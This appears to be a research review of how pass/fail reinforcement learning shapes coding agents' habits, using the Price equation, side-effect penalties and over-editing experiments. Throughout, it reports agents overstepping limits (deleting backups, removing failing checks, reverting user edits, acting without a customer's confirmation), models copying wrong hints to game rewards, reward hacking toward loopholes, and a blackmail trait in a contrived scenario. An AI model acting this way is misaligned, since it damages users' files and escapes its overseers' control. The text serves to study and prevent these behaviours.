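Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were none, hints had almost no influence by the end of training. Random guessing is right 25% of the time, so copying hints beats guessing only if they are right more often than that. The model was small and the prompt told it to reply with only a letter, which left it little room to work out the sum, so copying was probably the easiest way to a higher score.

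This hitchhiking differs from the kind in the simulation because copying a good hint causes correct answers, while the simulated trait only accompanied good actions. The covariance doesn't distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't have to in order to predict whether a habit will spread. The experiment is also the closest parallel to an agent that learns to make broad edits because they help it pass. The grader never checked for copying, and training with the same grader produced both models that copied hints and models that ignored them, depending on how often copying led to correct answers in the training tasks.

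The estimated total change came within 0.033 of the measured change in every version, averaged over the three runs. This is limited evidence that the method can predict changes, because the researchers needed the model from both before and after each update to calculate the weights. They describe the method as accounting and say that forecasting a whole run would need further assumptions about how the model changes. The agreement shows that they can estimate the terms from a modest number of samples (1,024 responses per update for each version of the hint), which makes it practical to track an unwanted habit during training.

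A third experiment comes closer to a forecast. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity, found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into simpler components. Before training, they measured how each feature correlated with correct answers, then picked the five with the most positive correlations, the five with the most negative and five near zero. They trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, so the same text always got the same score on each feature and transmission was zero.

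Over 20 updates, the positive features generally rose and the negative ones fell, while the neutral ones stayed near their starting levels overall, with some temporary movement. The changes leveled off after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. Correlations measured at the start predicted the direction of change but not its size or duration. The result for the neutral features is the most direct evidence here that training leaves irrelevant traits roughly where they were. But the run was very short, and a feature inside a model solving school problems is very different from an agent's habit of deleting files.

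The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides larger-scale evidence, using ideas from population genetics for the same purpose. The Beam team predicted how behaviors would change in reinforcement learning from how common each behavior was after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier imitation stage, and how much of an advantage it had under the reward. Other developers had reported that most safety-relevant behaviors are already in place after fine-tuning. The Beam team found that the fine-tuned model was a useful guide, but that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common a behavior was.

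Their equation for the reward follows from the Price equation if the trait is the reward itself. The covariance of the advantage with the reward is then the variance of the reward, or its standard deviation if the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The average reward therefore rises faster when the attempts in a group differ more in reward. The Beam team fitted a single constant on one run, then predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The reward scored these components, though, so the result supports the general dynamics more than it supports any claim about habits that no grader scores.

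### Varied training

Agents train on thousands of tasks, and a habit that helps on one may be useless on the next. On December 3, 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced the Trait Selection Decomposition framework. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures that make some traits more common than others, a subject dominated by qualitative arguments. Van der Weij, Schindler and their coauthors tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

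The first-order form of the Price equation suggests one way this could happen. Suppose each update on which a habit helps raises its odds by 1%, and a developer can run 1,000 updates. If all of them use one environment, the odds of a habit that helps there rise by a factor of about 21,000. If the developer divides the updates equally among ten environments, a habit that helps in only one of them is rewarded on 100 updates, and its odds rise by a factor of 2.7. The odds of a habit that helps in all ten still rise by a factor of about 21,000.

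If the general habit starts out a thousand times rarer than the specialized one, it ends up far less common with one environment but more common with ten. Similarly, in *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of reward-seeking, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even when its starting probability is very low.

The same reasoning could apply to overreach. A habit of removing whatever blocks progress, such as a failing check, a locked file or a missing permission, might help in many projects, while a habit of rewriting a particular configuration file would help in few, if any. Varied training would then favor the broader habit, which is also more worrying outside the sandbox. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and whether it happens depends on how often such obstacles appear in training tasks and whether removing them leads to a pass.

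The arithmetic also assumes that a habit learned in one environment carries over to the others, but an agent that can tell environments apart may learn separate behavior for each. A comment on *Physics of RL* raises the same concern about that work's model. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that alternating between training objectives can produce general strategies, strategies that depend on the situation, or repeated switching between strategies. The result depends partly on how easily the agent can distinguish the environments.

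### Predictions for overreach

For an agent trained only on whether its result passes, the equation leads to different expectations for different kinds of overreach.

| Relation to passing, within a task | Possible example | Expected effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| More common in passes | Editing every file that might contain the bug when the description is vague | Grows, even from a low starting rate |
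| More common in failures | Rewriting a settings file that other tests load | Shrinks |
| Equally common in both | Deleting an old backup that no test uses | Stays near its starting rate, or drifts |
| Never occurs in training | Emailing a customer, if the sandbox has no email | No direct selection |

The examples are guesses about how each habit relates to passing. Editing many files might help an agent that can't locate a bug and hurt one that can, because every extra edit is another chance to break a test. The relation has to be measured for each agent and set of tasks, and it can change as the agent improves.

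The third row matters most for judging deployed agents. If an agent deletes backups in 5% of its attempts after training, that figure doesn't show that the reward caused the habit, because the agent may have deleted them just as often before reinforcement learning. Testing the explanation requires measuring the habit at least before and after reinforcement learning, and preferably also comparing how often it appears in passing and failing attempts during training. If a habit unrelated to passing became more common, that would be evidence against the simple version of the mechanism.

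The last row depends on what the agent tries during training as well as on what the sandbox allows. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which behaviors the reward can evaluate. This applies to good habits too, so if an agent never checks whether a backup is the only copy before deleting it, training can't reinforce the check.

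The equation also gives the effect of penalizing a habit directly, which Soubki and colleagues suggest but did not test. If the grader subtracts λ from the reward whenever the trait is present, the covariance becomes Cov(R, z) − λVar(z), where Var is the variance. In the first row of the eight-attempt table, the covariance is 0.125 and the variance 0.25, so any penalty above 0.5 would make extra files less common. A smaller one would only slow their spread. The penalty also lets the agent learn from tasks on which every attempt passes. If four of eight passing attempts touched extra files, those four would now earn less, and training would favor the others. But the developer first needs a grader that can recognize the extra files as unnecessary.

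### Generalization and traits that travel together

Advantages are defined only for training tasks. When an agent works for a user, no hidden test scores the result, so the covariance with the advantage is undefined. The exact form of the equation still holds, because training also changes how likely the agent is to behave in a given way on users' requests. But these changes come from generalization, and no reward on those requests determines their direction.

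The arithmetic experiment shows a mild case. Copying hints helped the models in training, where at least half of the hints were right, and the models kept copying when every hint was wrong. The test questions had the same form as the training questions, so the habit only had to carry over to similar questions. An agent that learned to make broad edits in disposable sandboxes might also make them in a company's live project, or it might treat the two differently, and we can't use the Price equation to predict which.

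Predicting such transfer has proved difficult even under simpler conditions. A research group used supervised fine-tuning to train a model toward and away from each of 24 propensities, measured how each change affected all 24, and invited outsiders to predict the results. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports that the best entry had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects. When blank answers were counted as predictions of no effect, the best score was 0.30. Uninformed predictions would score about 0, and noise in the data limited the highest possible score to about 0.85.

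A model may also learn traits together in ways that no one can see in the individual examples. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies unwanted traits that Google's Gemini models acquire from supervised fine-tuning, including blackmail in a contrived scenario and confusion about the date. Removing the training examples that show the trait often works surprisingly poorly. For some sets of prompts, the trait remained after those examples were removed, but disappeared when a different model wrote the answers to the same prompts. Something else about the original answers seems to have transmitted the trait.

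Those experiments used imitation, and the mechanism may work differently when a model learns from rewards. If it is similar, a habit unrelated to passing in every training task could still grow because training reinforces something else that the model associates with it. For example, an agent rewarded for persistence might become more willing to work around restrictions, even if it never met a restriction in training. This would be an exception to the last row of the table, and measuring the habit in training attempts wouldn't reveal it.

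Small differences between runs can also lead to very different habits. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times with GRPO, on the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models described themselves very differently, with identities ranging from another company's model to a guardian angel. Zhong calls it a toy project, and the model chose its own rewards, so an early accident could change what it rewarded later. A fixed test suite doesn't allow that feedback, so drift under pass/fail training should be much slower. Still, a developer can't tell from a single run whether the reward selected an odd habit or it arose by chance.

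## Costs that fall after the episode ends

The system discards attempt B's sandbox after grading, so deleting the backup there harms no user and no later attempt. An agent with the same habit does damage when it works on files that somebody will need again.

Reinforcement learning tries to increase the return, which in an episode of T steps is the sum of the rewards:

G = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

A harm that occurs after step T has no weight, because the sum stops there. Checking more of the final state would not fix this. A grader that compared every file at step T would detect the missing backup, but it would still have to predict whether anyone would need it.

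A pass/fail grade can reflect damage that gets in the way of the agent's own later steps. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains agents on repairs that can involve more text than the model can read at once. The project and workspace persist until the agent prints a fixed line to submit its patch, so an agent that deletes a file early on and needs it later can fail the hidden tests. In longer episodes, the grade therefore reflects more of the damage the agent does, but only the part that stops it from passing.

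A developer could go further and combine several tasks on the same project into one episode. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured how an agent's earlier changes affect its later tasks, although they were testing agents, not training them. They built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent did the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the project developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes, and the gap grew to 14.0 points if all the earlier tests also had to pass.

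Agents did worse on agent-written code mainly when it already failed an earlier test, as two-thirds of those starting points did. When the inherited code passed those tests and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1). Chaining tasks would therefore mostly penalize broken code. It would probably do little about edits that are wider than necessary, and nothing about a backup that no later coding task uses.

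### A narrow fix and a wide fix

Suppose a pass is worth 1 to the user and earns the agent a reward of 1. A narrow fix, which changes only the line that looks faulty, passes 40% of the time. A wide fix, which changes everything that might be related, passes 60% of the time but also has a 5% chance of causing a harm worth −20 to the user, such as the loss of credentials that somebody then has to replace.

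| | Expected reward | User's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fix | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wide fix | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.40 |

The wide fix earns more reward, even though the user would be better off with no fix at all. Under the Price equation, it becomes more common because it passes 20 percentage points more often, and the covariance term doesn't include the 5% risk.

Now suppose the grader detects a share d of the harms and subtracts a penalty λ for each one it detects. The wide fix then earns 0.60 − 0.05dλ on average, which is less than 0.40 only if

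λ > 0.20 / (0.05d) = 4/d

The penalty must exceed 4 if the grader detects every harm, 8 if it detects half of them, and 40 if it detects one in ten. By comparison, a perfect attempt earns 1.

These penalties are also only just large enough to make the narrow fix earn more than the wide one. With perfect detection and a penalty of 5, an even wider fix that passed 70% of the time, with the same 5% risk, would earn 0.45. That is more than the narrow fix earns, but its value to the user would be −0.30. For the reward to match the user's value in general, the penalty has to be 20/d, where d is the probability of detection.

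The formula treats d as fixed, but training can push an agent toward harms that the grader misses. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) varied the penalties in simulated rule systems from zero to 20 times their normal size. The agents kept adapting toward loopholes that satisfied the changed rules as long as some reward was available.

Rare harms cause a further problem if the learner divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as in the original form of GRPO. In a group of 16, no advantage can then fall below −3.75, however large the penalty, just as a lone success gets +3.75. If half of the 16 attempts use the wide fix, about two-thirds of such groups contain no harm, and in those the wide fix has the higher average advantage. The other groups count against it, but the limit keeps them from offsetting this, and by a rough calculation the wide fix still gains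 slightly on average, whatever the size of the penalty. Dropping the division by the standard deviation removes the limit.

It may be easier to penalize the risky act than the harm, as the penalty on extra files does in the eight-attempt example. Here a penalty of just over 0.20 per wide fix is enough to make the narrow fix the better choice, if the grader can recognize every wide fix. The penalty applies in every group where an agent tries the wide fix, so learning doesn't depend on a rare accident. But it applies equally to wide fixes that the task needs.

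### Asking when nobody can answer

The user in the example might prefer that the agent ask a question first. Suppose the answer raises the narrow fix's pass rate from 40% to 70%, and the effort of replying lowers the value to the user by 0.05. Asking is then worth 0.65 to the user, more than either fix alone. It also earns the highest reward, 0.70, so training would encourage it.

If nobody can answer the agent's question, the pass rate stays at 40% at best, and it drops to 0 if asking ends the attempt. Asking does worse than the wide fix in both cases, so training makes asking rarer.

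Some testing software discourages agents from asking questions. OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness* documents a SWE-bench setup for coding agents in which every message to the user gets an automatic reply. The reply tells the agent to continue with whatever approach it thinks suitable and never to ask for human help. After repeated messages, it adds that the agent may give up. The documentation now describes this as OpenHands' former setup, and it was meant for evaluation, but an agent trained in such an environment would have no reason to ask anything.

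Even when a user is available, a pass/fail reward may teach an agent to ask for missing details, such as an order number, because they can help it pass. It may not teach the agent to ask permission before doing something risky, such as deleting a backup, because getting permission usually doesn't help it pass.

There is some evidence for this. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained a small Qwen model on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, with a reward that checked only the final database. They then tested the agent with some of the customer's sentences replaced by a marker for inaudible speech. When the missing sentence was the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18%, while the trained model went ahead 78% of the time.

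The agent had always heard the customer's reply in training, so it was never directly rewarded for acting without one. It presumably learned to follow a proposal with the action, regardless of the reply. In a separate run, Bao and colleagues hid sentences during training as well. When the missing sentence contained information such as an order number or an address, that agent asked for it 76% of the time. The two figures aren't a controlled comparison because the training conditions differed, but they are consistent with the distinction between information and permission.

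Rewarding questions didn't help much. In a set of booking tasks, Bao and colleagues tested two versions of a 0.1 bonus, the first for any attempt to recover missing information and the second only for successful attempts. Neither changed how often the agent tried or how often it completed the task. The bonus gave a signal different from the task reward in only 6.6% of groups in the first version and 1.9% in the second. Over a third of the first bonus went to routine questions after the customer's opening message.

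### Training with simulated users

Other training environments have changed how often agents ask. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave the agent a vague request and a tool for questioning the user, who is played by a language model that knows the precise request. Besides the task reward, the agent earns 0.05 if the user could answer all its questions from the precise request. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as exploring the code. The reward also depends on whether the agent follows the user's communication preferences.

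On a coding task, the agent asked at least one question on half of the vague requests before training and on all of them afterwards, and it still rarely asked on precise ones. Sun and colleagues also trained the same model on the task reward alone. This version did the task about as well as the first (56.8 against 56.3 out of 100), but it scored 42.5 against 75.6 for considerate questions, close to the 43.7 it started with. Its score for following preferences fell from 69.1 to 57.4.

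The agent in this experiment only had to name the functions that needed changing, so it couldn't damage anything. When 33 people with programming experience used the trained agent on full repairs, they rated it above the original model and about level with GPT-5. In 79% of cases, they thought it asked about the right number of questions. Some complained of generic questions and over-engineering, so rewarding good questions evidently didn't stop the agent from doing too much.

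Sun and colleagues also count some of the work that falls on the user later. If the agent answers a vague request incorrectly without asking any questions, their evaluation classifies the session as high-effort, because the user would have to find and correct the mistake. However, their training formula limits each attempt's reward to between 0 and 1, which would make it unsuitable for rare, severe harms. In the earlier example, the wide fix would still receive an average reward of at least 0.55, however large the penalty.

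In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate model to ask all its questions before a coding agent starts work. They removed information from SWE-bench problems and had GPT-5 play a user who knew the full description. The coding agent solved 22.4% of the problems without questions, 36.8% with the trained model's questions and 41.6% with the full description. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, the agent solved a similar share, 35.6%, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per problem, compared with 3.0 for the trained model.

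The reward came from a language model that judged the questions themselves, because running the coding agent on every set of questions during training would have cost too much. Removing the part of the reward for questions that a user could answer lowered success to 24.4%. The experiment shows that questions can improve the result and that a model can learn which ones to ask. But this training doesn't cover an agent that finds a suspicious-looking backup halfway through a repair and needs to ask about it then.

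Training with a simulated user can also teach an agent bad habits. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent earned reward for the information it obtained. The simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its request whenever the agent asked whether there was anything else, so the agent learned to repeat that question. *MIMESIS* (2026) aims to make simulators more realistic by training them on human conversations and on people's explanations of why they sent a message and how they reacted to the reply. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) varies how many questions the assistant may ask during training, then tests it with real people and measures both the burden on them and the quality of the result.

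At least one company has used a simulated user to train a released coding agent not to undo a user's edits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the work. In training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. Any damage to those edits then occurs before the episode ends, so the reward can reflect it. OpenAI therefore rewarded more than passing tests, but the method protects only the edits that the simulated user makes.

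### Penalties for side effects

Researchers studied this problem well before language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. A designer can add that penalty but can't list everything else the robot might break. The paper suggests penalizing change to the environment in general, or limiting how much change the agent may cause.

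Any such penalty needs a baseline to measure change against. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, would penalize the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, so the agent might try to prevent them. The paper also considers comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind included a test of the problem in AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection of small simulated environments. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarizes the task as moving from one place to another without leaving the environment in an irreversible state. A box stands in the way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it. The reward depends only on reaching the goal and the time taken. A separate score, which the agent never receives, penalizes the stuck box. The environment tests whether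 an agent avoids damage that its reward leaves out, but doesn't propose a penalty to use in training.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, does propose one. It defines how easily an agent in state x could get to state y as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps needed, γ is a number slightly below 1, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could act. R is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. Renaming a file would cost almost nothing because the agent can rename it back. Deleting the only copy of some credentials would make every state that contains them unreachable.

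*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), also by Krakovna and colleagues, addresses the episode boundary more directly by rewarding an agent for remaining able to complete other tasks that it might receive later. It excludes tasks that would have been impossible under a baseline course of action, such as doing nothing. An agent would therefore lose reward for deleting a backup if one of the possible later tasks needed it, even if the agent never received that task.

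Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a set of extra goals in place of a list of states. Let Q_i(s, a) be how well the agent could do on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and let a_0 be doing nothing. The penalty is

|Q_1(s, a) − Q_1(s, a_0)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, a_0)|

The agent also pays when its abilities increase, so granting itself administrator rights would incur a penalty even if it broke nothing.

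No published training run for a language-model agent appears to use Turner's method or either of Krakovna's in its original form. All three require estimates of what the agent could still achieve from each state, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder on a computer with thousands of files. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the extra goals with scores from other models and compares each action with a cautious alternative instead of with doing nothing. But it uses the penalty to choose among proposed actions, not to train the agent.

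Methods that have been used in training rely on simpler rules about actions. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label each of an agent's tools by its effect. A tool is destructive if nobody can undo its effect, so sending an email counts as destructive. The agent must propose a destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it, a rule that requires no comparison with a baseline state. They fine-tuned small models on examples that follow the rule. The models learned to ask for confirmation before using destructive tools they had seen in training, but this behavior carried over only partly to new tools. None learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was ambiguous.

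*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) comes closest to adding a side-effect penalty to pass/fail training. It keeps the outcome reward and adds a penalty whenever a rule flags a command as harmful, such as one that deletes a whole directory or drops a database. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 3.71 violations per episode after training on the outcome alone and 0.66 with the penalty. The model trained with the penalty also took about three times as many productive actions, so it wasn't avoiding violations simply by doing less.

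The two versions solved 12.2% and 9.7% of the tasks, too few to tell whether the penalty made the agent less capable. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the violations came from training on the outcome, because both models were measured after training. In a separate test, Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, and task success fell to zero in every run. Doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid a penalty, so the agent also needs a reward for finishing the task.

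## Training for passing alone compared with training that also scores the edit

Experiments on program repair test whether rewarding outcomes alone makes an unwanted habit more common, and they do so more directly than Li and Shi's comparison. Researchers train one copy of a model on test results alone and another on a reward that also scores the edit, keeping the other settings the same. The better experiments also measure the model before training. The researchers track over-editing, in which a repair works but changes more code than it needs to. Over-editing is easy to count and mostly doesn't affect test results.

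Most of the models in these experiments are not agents. In each attempt, they receive a faulty program and return a corrected one in a single reply, without a shell or any other files.

### What test-only training did

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on 5,274 short Python programs with artificial single-line bugs. The models made six attempts at each program. The prompt told them to fix only the bugs and make minimal edits, so an unnecessary edit broke an explicit instruction that the grader didn't check.

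During test-only training of the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, the average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines and kept growing after the pass rate had begun to level off. The researchers also asked the model to debug 200 programs that were already correct. It left 30.8% untouched at the start of training and 20.5% by the end.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that test-only rewards are the root cause of over-editing, but their results on programs outside the training set are more mixed. The table shows each model's results before and after test-only training, on 1,205 faulty programs and 1,512 correct ones. Edit precision is the share of changed lines that were necessary for the repair.

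| Model | Faulty programs repaired | Edit precision | Lines changed | Correct programs left untouched | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 35.8% → 30.0% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 30.6% → 19.3% | 19.3% → 17.8% |
| 9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 36.6% → 30.7% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| 27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 49.8% → 43.2% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 31.1% → 26.9% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

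Precision fell at every model size, and all three models left fewer correct programs unchanged. But all three also broke fewer correct programs, and the two smaller models changed slightly fewer lines than before.

Before this experiment's training, the 4B model already changed about 15 lines to fix single-line bugs, so most of its over-editing did not come from that training. Alibaba had trained these models earlier, possibly with similar rewards.

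The size of the drop in precision is also uncertain. In a separate 4B experiment, test-only training ended at 33.4% precision instead of 30.0%, which would make the drop 2.4 points instead of 5.8. On a harder set of multi-line and repository-level bugs, precision changed by −2.7, +0.1 and −9.0 points at the three model sizes.

However, these averages understate how much less precise the successful repairs became. An edit that fixes nothing has a precision of 0, so fixing more bugs should have raised the average. Dividing precision by recall (the share of bugs fixed) gives a rough precision for successful repairs alone, which fell from 74% to 50% for the 4B model, from 83% to 61% for the 9B model and from 67% to 61% for the 27B model.

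### Why edits could become both shorter and less precise

Before training, Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each task and found that smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass, with a correlation of 0.13 for the 4B model and 0.14 for the 9B model. By the covariance rule, training should have made edits slightly smaller. The line counts on new programs fit that prediction, but the growth on the training tasks and the loss of precision don't.

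All passing attempts at a task have the same advantage, so if training could reweight each attempt separately, the mix of edits among them would never change. Some other effect must explain why successful repairs became less precise. The trained models may solve harder tasks, and solve them by rewriting more. Or a model may learn general approaches, such as how widely to edit, and the approaches that pass more often become more common.

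An invented example shows how the second explanation could fit a weak correlation in favor of small edits. Suppose every bug needs a one-line repair and the model starts with three approaches:

| Approach | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change one line | 60% | 50% |
| Change four lines | 20% | 60% |
| Rewrite 30 lines | 20% | 30% |

The correlation between smaller edits and passing is about 0.17 here, close to the measured values, mainly because the long rewrites often fail. As training favors the edits that pass more often, the rewrites disappear and the average edit falls from 7.4 lines to about 3. Four-line edits then gradually replace one-line edits, and the average rises toward 4. The model ends up changing fewer lines than at the start, but only a quarter of those changes are necessary.

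In the real run, though, edits on the training tasks grew in the first 50 steps, shrank in the next 50 and then grew again, roughly in line with the pass rate. The published correlations cover only the untrained models, so we don't know whether larger edits became more likely to pass later in training. Measuring the pass rate for each size of edit at several points in training would test this explanation.

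The two sets of line counts are also hard to compare. Before training, the 4B model averaged 15.3 lines on new programs, far above either figure for the training tasks. The numbers would be easier to reconcile if 3.94 lines was a low point partway through the run, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it was.

Chance may also have contributed. Each update used 32 tasks, compared with 1,568 in Dong and colleagues' largest runs, so random correlations between edit size and passing would be several times larger. The test-only results in the table come from a single run at each size.

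### Programs with nothing to fix

The decline in untouched programs has a simpler explanation. Every training program contained a bug, so returning the code unchanged, as attempt D did, always failed. Training made that response less likely, and the effect seems to have carried over to correct programs.

The prompt also described even the correct programs as buggy, and some of the unnecessary edits came from that false claim. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to look for a bug first and return the code unchanged if it found none. The untrained 4B, 9B and 27B models then left 68.3%, 71.0% and 75.5% of correct programs unchanged. After test-only training, the figures were 51.4%, 51.5% and 67.9%. These gaps are wider than with the original prompt, which makes this some of the paper's best evidence that test-only training teaches unnecessary editing.

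The fall in broken programs fits the same explanation. A program counts as broken if its tests fail after the edit, and test-only training punishes failed tests. Of the correct programs it edited, the 4B model broke about 28% before training and 22% afterward. The share fell from 29% to 16% for the 9B model and from 22% to 17% for the 27B model. The models made more unnecessary edits, but fewer that caused tests to fail. Nobody measured whether those edits changed behavior that the tests don't cover.

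Adding correct programs to the training set can reverse the habit. The researchers added 1,055 of them and rewarded the model on these for passing the tests and changing as few lines as possible. The 4B model then left 73.7% of new correct programs untouched. Its precision on faulty programs rose to 53.9%, even though training on those still rewarded only passing the tests. Its pass rate was 50.6%, compared with 55.1% after ordinary test-only training. Wei and colleagues saw a similar result when their model's input also included files that needed no change.

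### A clearer increase in two programming languages

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, found stronger growth in edit size in older Qwen models. They trained separate models to repair Python and Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The training prompt did not ask for small edits. As test-only training went on, the edit cost (the number of line changes divided by the length of the faulty program) rose above 0.6.

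They also counted how many attempts passed with an edit no larger than the reference repair. Each cell below gives the pass rate, then these attempts as a share of all passing attempts. EA-GRPO is their reward with an edit penalty.

| Task and model | Untrained | Test-only reward | EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 3B | 53.8%, 63% | 80.5%, 43% | 79.1%, 86% |
| Python, 7B | 86.3%, 70% | 89.8%, 53% | 91.2%, 90% |
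| Verilog, 3B | 45.9%, 74% | 47.9%, 39% | 52.6%, 71% |
| Verilog, 7B | 57.4%, 64% | 68.4%, 12% | 68.7%, 99% |

Test-only training made passing repairs larger in all four cases. Because this measure covers only repairs that passed, failed rewrites can't distort it. The effect also carried over between languages. After test-only training on Python, the share of Verilog attempts that passed with no excess edit fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. Ke and colleagues used the same training data, number of steps and settings for the test-only reward and the reward that also scores the edit.

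The prompt didn't ask the model to keep its edits small, which could explain why the effect was stronger here than in *PreciseCoder*. Without that instruction, a model may treat a larger rewrite as an acceptable solution. The models and bugs also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

### Three rewards that score the edit

EA-GRPO penalizes large edits only when most attempts in a group pass. For a passing attempt in such a group, the reward is

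R = 1 − β × σ((D − μ) / s)

where D is the attempt's edit cost, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the cost among the group's passing attempts. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If too few attempts pass, every passing attempt simply gets 1, and failures always get 0. Ke and colleagues set the threshold at 80% of the group and β at 0.05. In a group of eight, at least seven attempts have to pass before the penalty applies, and a passing attempt never earns less than 0.95.

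Such a small penalty can still have a large effect because Ke and colleagues' version of GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts pass, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and the division scales up those differences and cancels β. The threshold seems to matter less. When Ke and colleagues removed it for the 7B Python model but kept β at 0.05, the pass rate and the share of minimal repairs each changed by less than half a percentage point. Raising β to 0.25 with the threshold in place lowered the pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8%.

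Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, compare the model's edit with a known repair. Let C be the faulty program, G the known repair and M the model's repair. The distance d between two programs is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. The excess edit distance is

e(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

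A passing repair scores 0.1 − e(M), where e(M) is its excess, and a failed repair scores −0.2. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores lower than a failed one.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on types of bug it hadn't seen in training. With a reward for correctness alone, it repaired 73.5% of the programs, with an average excess of 0.189 among the passing repairs. With the full reward, it repaired 78.2%, with an average excess of 0.050. The comparison shows that scoring the edit leads to smaller repairs, but it can't show whether training on correctness alone made repairs larger, because they don't report the untrained model's results on this test.

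Zhu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate minimal repairs. It then fixed 93.2% of programs with familiar types of bug but only 45.8% of those with new types. Its edits were tiny in both cases, but a small edit is of little use if the bug remains, so edit size has to be judged together with the pass rate.

PreciseCoder's reward checks which of the changed lines are useful. For each bug i, the grader starts from the reference repair, replaces the part that fixes bug i with the model's edit, and runs the tests. Let fix_i be 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. Let n_i be the number of lines in the smallest part of the model's edit that still fixes the bug, with a cap slightly above the length of the reference fix. For m bugs and ℓ changed lines,

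recall = (fix_1 + … + fix_m) / m

precision = (fix_1 × n_1 + … + fix_m × n_m) / ℓ

The grader combines precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and counts recall as 1 whenever the whole program passes. The reward is two-thirds of the test result plus one-third of the F1 score. If an attempt fixes a one-line bug but also changes three unrelated lines, its precision is 1/4, its F1 score is 0.4 and its reward is 0.8, compared with 1 for a one-line repair. In training, the learner standardizes the two parts of the reward separately within each group before adding them. The researchers chose the weights so that, in a group of six, a passing attempt always has a higher advantage than a failing one.

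Zhan and colleagues compared this reward with EA-GRPO on the same models and data:

| Model and reward | Faulty programs repaired | Edit precision | Lines changed | Correct programs left untouched | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% | 18.8% |
| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B, EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 | 47.0% | 13.5% |
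| 9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
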